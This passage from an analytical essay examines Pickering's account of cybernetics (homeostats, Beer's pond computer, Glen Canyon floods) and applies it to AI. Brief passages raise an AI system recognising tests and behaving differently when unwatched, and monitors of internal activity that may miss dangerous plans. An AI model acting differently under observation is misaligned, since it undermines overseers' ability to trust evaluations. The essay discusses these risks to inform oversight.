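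Pickering's remark about pattern recognition has held up less well than his grouping. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the 3-SAT problem, which resembles the search for a good setting of 1,000 parts. The task is to decide whether any combination of positions for n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three switches. There are 2^n combinations. It isn't necessary to try them all, but the hypothesis was that the time needed for the hardest cases must still grow exponentially with n. Many results in computer science relied on this hypothesis. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

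A system that only matched new cases to familiar ones would be more likely to repeat the hypothesis than to overturn it. We could still say that the network recognises patterns at every step of a proof, but then "recognising patterns" includes reasoning and no longer distinguishes neural networks from people. Pickering is still right on the narrower point that naming things is a poor model of what people know, but that is no longer much of an objection to neural networks.

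However, the proof does not make neural networks more cybernetic, because it is a chain of statements, each following from earlier ones, and Pickering associates that kind of knowledge with symbolic AI. The proof therefore undermines his reason for grouping neural networks with symbolic AI but gives some support to the grouping itself.

### Does adaptation need a model?

Pickering's contrast depends on the assumption that a machine can adapt without representing its surroundings, and Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model. Ashby seems to have come to a different view, since in 1970 he and the engineer Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

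The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They defined a good regulator as one that makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state. If its responses to the same state led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always giving the response that led to the more common one. They used "model" to mean only a fixed rule of this sort, from states to responses.

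By that standard, a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is cold contains a model of the room. If one response suits every state, a machine that always gives that response has a model too. Under the theorem, outcomes also count as good if they are predictable, so a regulator that kept a house at exactly freezing point would score perfectly. Brooks could have accepted all of this, since the layers of Genghis linked what the robot sensed to what it did.

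The two-unit homeostat shows how little such a model can contain. Suppose the second magnet stands for the environment, which fixes a, and the machine can change only b. If a is 2, the machine will settle with b at −2, and if a is −2, with b at 2. An observer could then work out a from b, so b carries one fact about the environment, although nothing in the machine uses that fact to reason. Pickering told The Santiago Boys that the homeostat had no representations inside it, which is still right if a representation has to play a part in reasoning.

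A stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions, and John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, proposed one set in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator has to store its observations in a limited memory before it receives one of many possible goals, so it has to keep whatever information about the system might matter for any of them. If it had a single goal fixed in advance, it could discard most of that information.

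Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a related result in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025). If an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. Suppose that a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The observer asks the agent to press it 100 times and to choose what will count as success, either the door opening at most 30 times or it opening more than 30 times. The observer repeats the offer with 31, 32 and so on. A competent agent will switch from the second option to the first near the number of openings it should expect, so the observer can estimate the probability from where the agent switches. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals.

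The same paper shows that agents whose goals extend only to the next step need not contain such a model, so the result does not apply to the tortoises or Genghis. It concerns machines that can pursue many distant goals, as today's AI agents increasingly do. Even for these machines, it proves only that the information is present in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the network holds or consults anything like a map. A homeostat's settings also carry information implicitly, though far less of it.

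The proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, and that the probabilities never change. Beer's exceedingly complex systems violate the last condition, and often the first. If someone changes the lock on the door, the agent's choices will at first reveal the old probability. The agent then has to press the button again to see what happens, much as the homeostat had to search again when Ashby lifted off the glass fibre.

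## What does his reading imply for machines that cannot be predicted or specified?

Pickering advises people who deal with surprising systems to act, watch what happens and expect to revise their approach, much as an agent that meets a changed lock has to try the button again, however well it knew the old one. He developed this general stance from cases involving rivers, factories and mental hospitals. Any lesson for today's AI systems is an inference from his work, not a claim he makes.

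### A tortoise that lost its light

Even a small machine can surprise its builder. Walter gave one of his tortoises a learning circuit called CORA, short for "conditioned reflex analogue". He based it on the work of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who had taught dogs to salivate at the sound of a bell. According to the Science Museum Group, the robot learned to connect a light with a whistle. After enough pairings, it could respond to the whistle alone as it did to the light.

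The trouble came when the same whistle was paired with two different things. Suppose Walter blows it whenever the tortoise sees its lamp, and later whenever the tortoise hits an obstacle. The whistle is now linked to both approaching and backing away. Carrigan's *Driving robots mad* quotes Walter's account of the result, as given in Pickering's 2010 book. Both the light and the sound could now make the tortoise withdraw, so that it "can no longer approach its source of nourishment". Walter compared this to neurosis in people who have had an "inconsistent education". The circuit was built to learn each association, but nobody had trained the tortoise to avoid its lamp.

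In his 2023 paper, Pickering says that the tortoise with CORA surprised Walter to the point where he could not understand it. Pickering calls this "inscrutability" and argues that even a few simple interacting parts can produce an effectively unlimited range of behaviour. But Walter did explain one surprising failure, the tortoise's withdrawal from the lamp, because he knew the circuit well enough to work out how the associations had come into conflict.

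Pickering says that the simplest exceedingly complex systems he knows are certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In one that the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, and 0 otherwise, but this result is swapped if the left-hand neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues to look random. We know the whole rule, but the ordinary way to find the thousandth row is to work out all the rows before it.

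So we can know every part of a system and still have to run it to see what it does. That doesn't make the system unknowable, because anyone can run the automaton as often as they like. Developers can also run copies of a neural network thousands of times before they release it, which nobody can do with a river or an economy. But they can't run it in every situation where it will later be used.

### A pond in charge of a steel mill

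Walter designed CORA and was then surprised by it, whereas Beer and Pask wanted a machine that nobody had designed. Beer said that building a machine from separate parts requires a blueprint, and that drawing one up "is just what we do not want to do". He thought nobody could calculate in advance what a factory should do when people stopped buying its product. He planned to find a living system that already coped with change and connect it to the factory.

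Pickering describes how far Beer got with this at Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. Beer's team reduced nineteen daily measures, such as the tons of material bought, to twelve numbers, six about the mill and six about its surroundings. Human managers used these numbers to make decisions, but Beer hoped to eventually replace the managers with a living system, such as a pond. The mill and the pond would "veto" each other. If the mill's condition disturbed the pond, the pond would rearrange itself and its instructions to the mill would change, and this would repeat until both were stable.

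Beer first tried *Daphnia*, or water fleas, which he fed iron filings so that they would respond to magnets. They excreted the filings, which floated in the tank as tiny magnets and disrupted the colony. He then tried *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that react to light, but they tended to lie still. Finally he set up a tank of mixed pond life, with lamps to send signals in and photocells to read the response, but none of these systems was ever used to run anything.

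Ponds adapt well to heat, rain and chemicals, but in ways that keep a pond going. Pickering blames the project's failure on the difficulty of "getting ponds to care about us", but a better connection between pond and factory would not have been enough. He notes that Beer never defined the factory's "essential variable", the quantity that the system had to keep within limits. Profit and worker safety, for example, would sometimes have required opposite decisions. Unless Beer chose a variable, the pond might have settled most easily with the mill closed, because the mill's lamps would then never have changed.

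The electrochemical cell did better because its trainers supplied the aim. Pask ran a current between small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of iron grew between them. A thread conducts better than the solution, so each one changed where the current flowed and where the next threads would grow. The cell's past therefore affected its later responses. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* says the device grew an "ear", which happened because Beer and Pask rewarded responses to sound. According to The Santiago Boys interview, they could have chosen magnetic fields instead.

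An essay on Metanexus explains how they hoped to train a factory manager in the same way. A human manager would watch the system and reinforce the moves he or she approved of, then withdraw and leave it in charge once it performed acceptably. AI companies do something similar when they reward a language model's better attempts, and their method seems to have the same weakness. Approval shows only that the system did what its trainer liked while the trainer was watching, not what it will do afterwards. It also leaves open whose approval should count. According to Boden, Walter himself pointed out that his machines could be adapted to make a better "self-directing missile".

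### Control without a blueprint

A manager who treats a pond or a cell as a black box doesn't need to know what happens inside it. Pickering quotes Beer defending machines whose intermediate results nobody could read. Beer argued that a factory needs to use an answer but doesn't need to see it.

Beer had a practical way to do this with forecasts. Suppose a model predicts that a mill will produce 100 tons a day, but the mill keeps producing 80. Beer would multiply the next prediction by 0.8, the ratio of actual to expected output. This corrects for everything the model left out, and nobody has to find out whether the cause is an old furnace or a badly planned shift. He said he had used this kind of correction successfully for ten years. It works for errors that persist, but if the furnace breaks down tomorrow, the ratio will be wrong until new figures come in.

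Beer took the same approach to larger models. He wanted plans to be "continuously aborting", meaning that people should keep checking them against results and drop them when they failed. In *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, Pickering (2025) gives a reason for this caution even when a plan succeeds. The pesticide DDT killed insects, as its makers intended, but it also killed songbirds. He calls such side effects "performative excess". If we apply the idea to AI, a system can meet its specification and still do harm that nobody thought to test for.

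Pickering's chapter in Hui's collection shows how Beer built Pask's idea of control as conversation into organisations. Managers could propose a change in production, but the planners could reject it and send back a different proposal, and this continued until they reached one both could accept. This idea of control is demanding because each side must be able to refuse what the other proposes.

### Floods on the Colorado

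Pickering's main present-day example is the Glen Canyon Dam, completed on the Colorado River in 1963. The dam generated electricity as planned, but it also held back sediment. Downstream, sandbanks wore away, native plants and fish came under threat, and alien species moved in.

In 1983 the lake behind the dam was close to overflowing, so engineers made an emergency release of a huge amount of water. The flood happened to rebuild the sandbanks, though they soon began to erode again. This led to a programme of deliberate floods, in which the operators open the gates, monitor the changes downstream and adjust the next flood accordingly. They later learned to time the floods for when heavy rain had filled two tributaries, the Paria and the Little Colorado, with extra sediment. According to Pickering, this has partly restored the ecosystem, although the sandbanks still erode between floods and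 the operators have to keep repeating them.

Pickering describes the Glen Canyon programme as acting with nature instead of on it, and as finding out what nature "wants to do". But people chose the goal, because they preferred sandbanks and native fish. The river flowed just as readily past eroded banks. People also kept the dam, its electricity and control of the gates. Glen Canyon is therefore less of a conversation than Pickering suggests, but a better model for handling a risky system, because the operators kept their goal fixed, changed their methods in response to the results and could close the gates.

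AI developers could work in a similar way by releasing a system to a few users, monitoring it and widening its use in stages. A river responds to a test flood as it would to any other flood of that size, but an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently. If it did, good results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Who adapts to whom

Ashby considered two ways of connecting homeostats. In a symmetric arrangement, all of them can change their own wiring. In an asymmetric one, a single homeostat stays fixed and the others have to adapt to it.

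Pickering says Ashby saw psychiatry as asymmetric. The doctor stayed the same, while the patient had to go through one upheaval after another until he or she was more or less normal. Ashby imagined a "Blitz therapy" of LSD, hypnosis and electric shocks. But he saw social planning as symmetric, with planners and the public adapting to each other. Pickering prefers the symmetric kind. One of his examples is Kingsley Hall, a London house where Laing and other psychiatrists lived alongside their patients in the later 1960s. They prescribed no drugs or shocks, and the idea was that living there might change the psychiatrists too.

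The two-magnet homeostat shows a difficulty with this preference. Each magnet's push on the other was either 2 or −2, and the pair settled only if the two pushes had opposite signs. Suppose people control the first push and an AI system controls the second. Both start at 2, so the pair is unstable, and the people want to keep theirs at 2.

| Arrangement | People's setting | AI system's setting |
|---|---|---|
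| Asymmetric, people fixed | 2 | −2 |
| Asymmetric, AI system fixed | −2 | 2 |
| Symmetric, first outcome | 2 | −2 |
| Symmetric, second outcome | −2 | 2 |

If people and an AI system both redraw their settings at random, two symmetric outcomes are equally likely. Either the system comes to serve the people, or the people learn to put up with it. The two are equally stable, but in the second the people have given up the setting they wanted. We therefore can't tell from balance alone which has happened.

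Some adaptation by people is harmless, such as learning how to phrase a request. Pickering says that Pask expected biological computers to have their own style of management, and that people would have to find out what it was and whether they could live with it. That leaves them free to reject the machine if they can't. A reasonable rule for AI would be to keep a few things fixed, above all people's ability to stop the system, and to let both sides adapt in other respects. Pickering doesn't propose this rule, but it is compatible with his position, since he doesn't think we can or should entirely give up imposing human plans on the world.

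Ashby's psychiatry, however, shows the risk of keeping one party fixed while the other adapts, because the doctor may be wrong. People are also not a single party, so an AI system might adapt to the company that made it while everyone else had to adapt to the system. Beer faced a version of this problem in Chile, where he helped design Cybersyn, a control system for the economy, for Salvador Allende's government. He meant information and objections to flow in both directions, but according to Pickering, some factions hoped to use it to send orders one way after the military coup of 1973.

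### When there is no second try

Trial and error works only if we survive the errors. A homeostat in place of Ashby's miswired automatic pilot would let the aircraft's roll grow before correcting it. That might be acceptable at high altitude, but not just above a runway. Some mistakes with AI could be as final as a crash. If a system helped someone release a dangerous virus, for example, developers could not undo the harm by adjusting the next version.

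Pickering's work suggests a reply, though he doesn't address this case. Attempts at complete control can also end in disaster. He borrows the historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch's term "falling height" for how more powerful technology causes greater wreckage when it fails. In Pickering's example, putting out every small wildfire lets dead wood build up until a huge fire breaks out, whereas Aboriginal Australians prevented such fires by frequently setting small ones.

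This is a good argument for letting AI systems fail early, in places where the damage is limited. But it works only if we know beforehand which trials can do only limited damage. Aboriginal fire-setters knew the wind, the plants and the landscape in detail, while the developers of a new AI model have had little time to learn about it. A more capable system can also do more damage during a test. Where a mistake would be permanent, developers need some grounds for confidence before the first trial, and treating the system as a black box can't provide them.

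### Morozov's question

When the technology critic Evgeny Morozov interviewed Pickering for The Santiago Boys, he raised the problem of the pond's missing goal in another form. He pointed out that a polluting company is also "acting in the world", and might even use cybernetic methods to get around the law. He asked whether cybernetics needed a standard for judging which of its uses are good.

"I'm not so sure," Pickering answered. He said cybernetics opens up more ways for people to organise themselves and makes them ask what sort of world they want. When Morozov suggested that Hayek might defend the market as a cybernetic system, Pickering replied that markets are fixed and rely on a fixed picture of what people are like, while cybernetics is experimental.

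This does not answer the question. Openness to experiment doesn't separate good experiments from bad ones, or cybernetics from markets, where firms often try things without knowing whether they will work. Pickering also relies on his own standard in the same interview, when he complains that companies such as Google may organise themselves flexibly at the lower levels but serve a narrow view of what people are for. He is entitled to that judgement, but it doesn't follow from unknowability or adaptation.

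Beer at least offered a way for people to express their own judgements. Pickering describes Beer's idea of giving citizens dials, called algedometers, to show how pleased or displeased they were. A large display beside a politician on television would show the total, so that everyone could see it and know that the politician could too. Users' ratings of chatbots resemble these dials. Both can show that people are unhappy, but neither can determine whose displeasure should matter when people disagree, or protect someone outside the audience. Morozov wanted a criterion for those decisions.

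### Looking inside

A final objection is that AI systems are artefacts. The developers of a neural network can read every number in it. They can also stop it in the middle of a calculation, change a single weight and run it again from the same point, which nobody can do with the Colorado River. Pickering contrasts the modern sciences, which try to open black boxes, with cybernetics, which tries to get along with them. When developers can examine a network this easily, treating it as a black box seems to give up too soon on understanding it.

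Reading the numbers does not explain them, however. A large network has billions of weights, and as with the cellular automaton, developers can know every one and still have to run the whole network to see what it does. Interpretability research looks for patterns in a network's internal activity that people can understand, such as one that appears whenever a text mentions a particular place. Finding such a pattern explains part of the network, but not all of it.

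Such partial findings count against a strict black-box approach, because they use information beyond a system's inputs and outputs. But they would fit Beer's broader view of models as guides that people keep checking and replacing. They could also help prevent irreversible mistakes, since a monitor that reads a system's internal activity might detect a dangerous plan before the system acts on it. A monitor can miss things, so developers would have to test it first on failures they can recover from.
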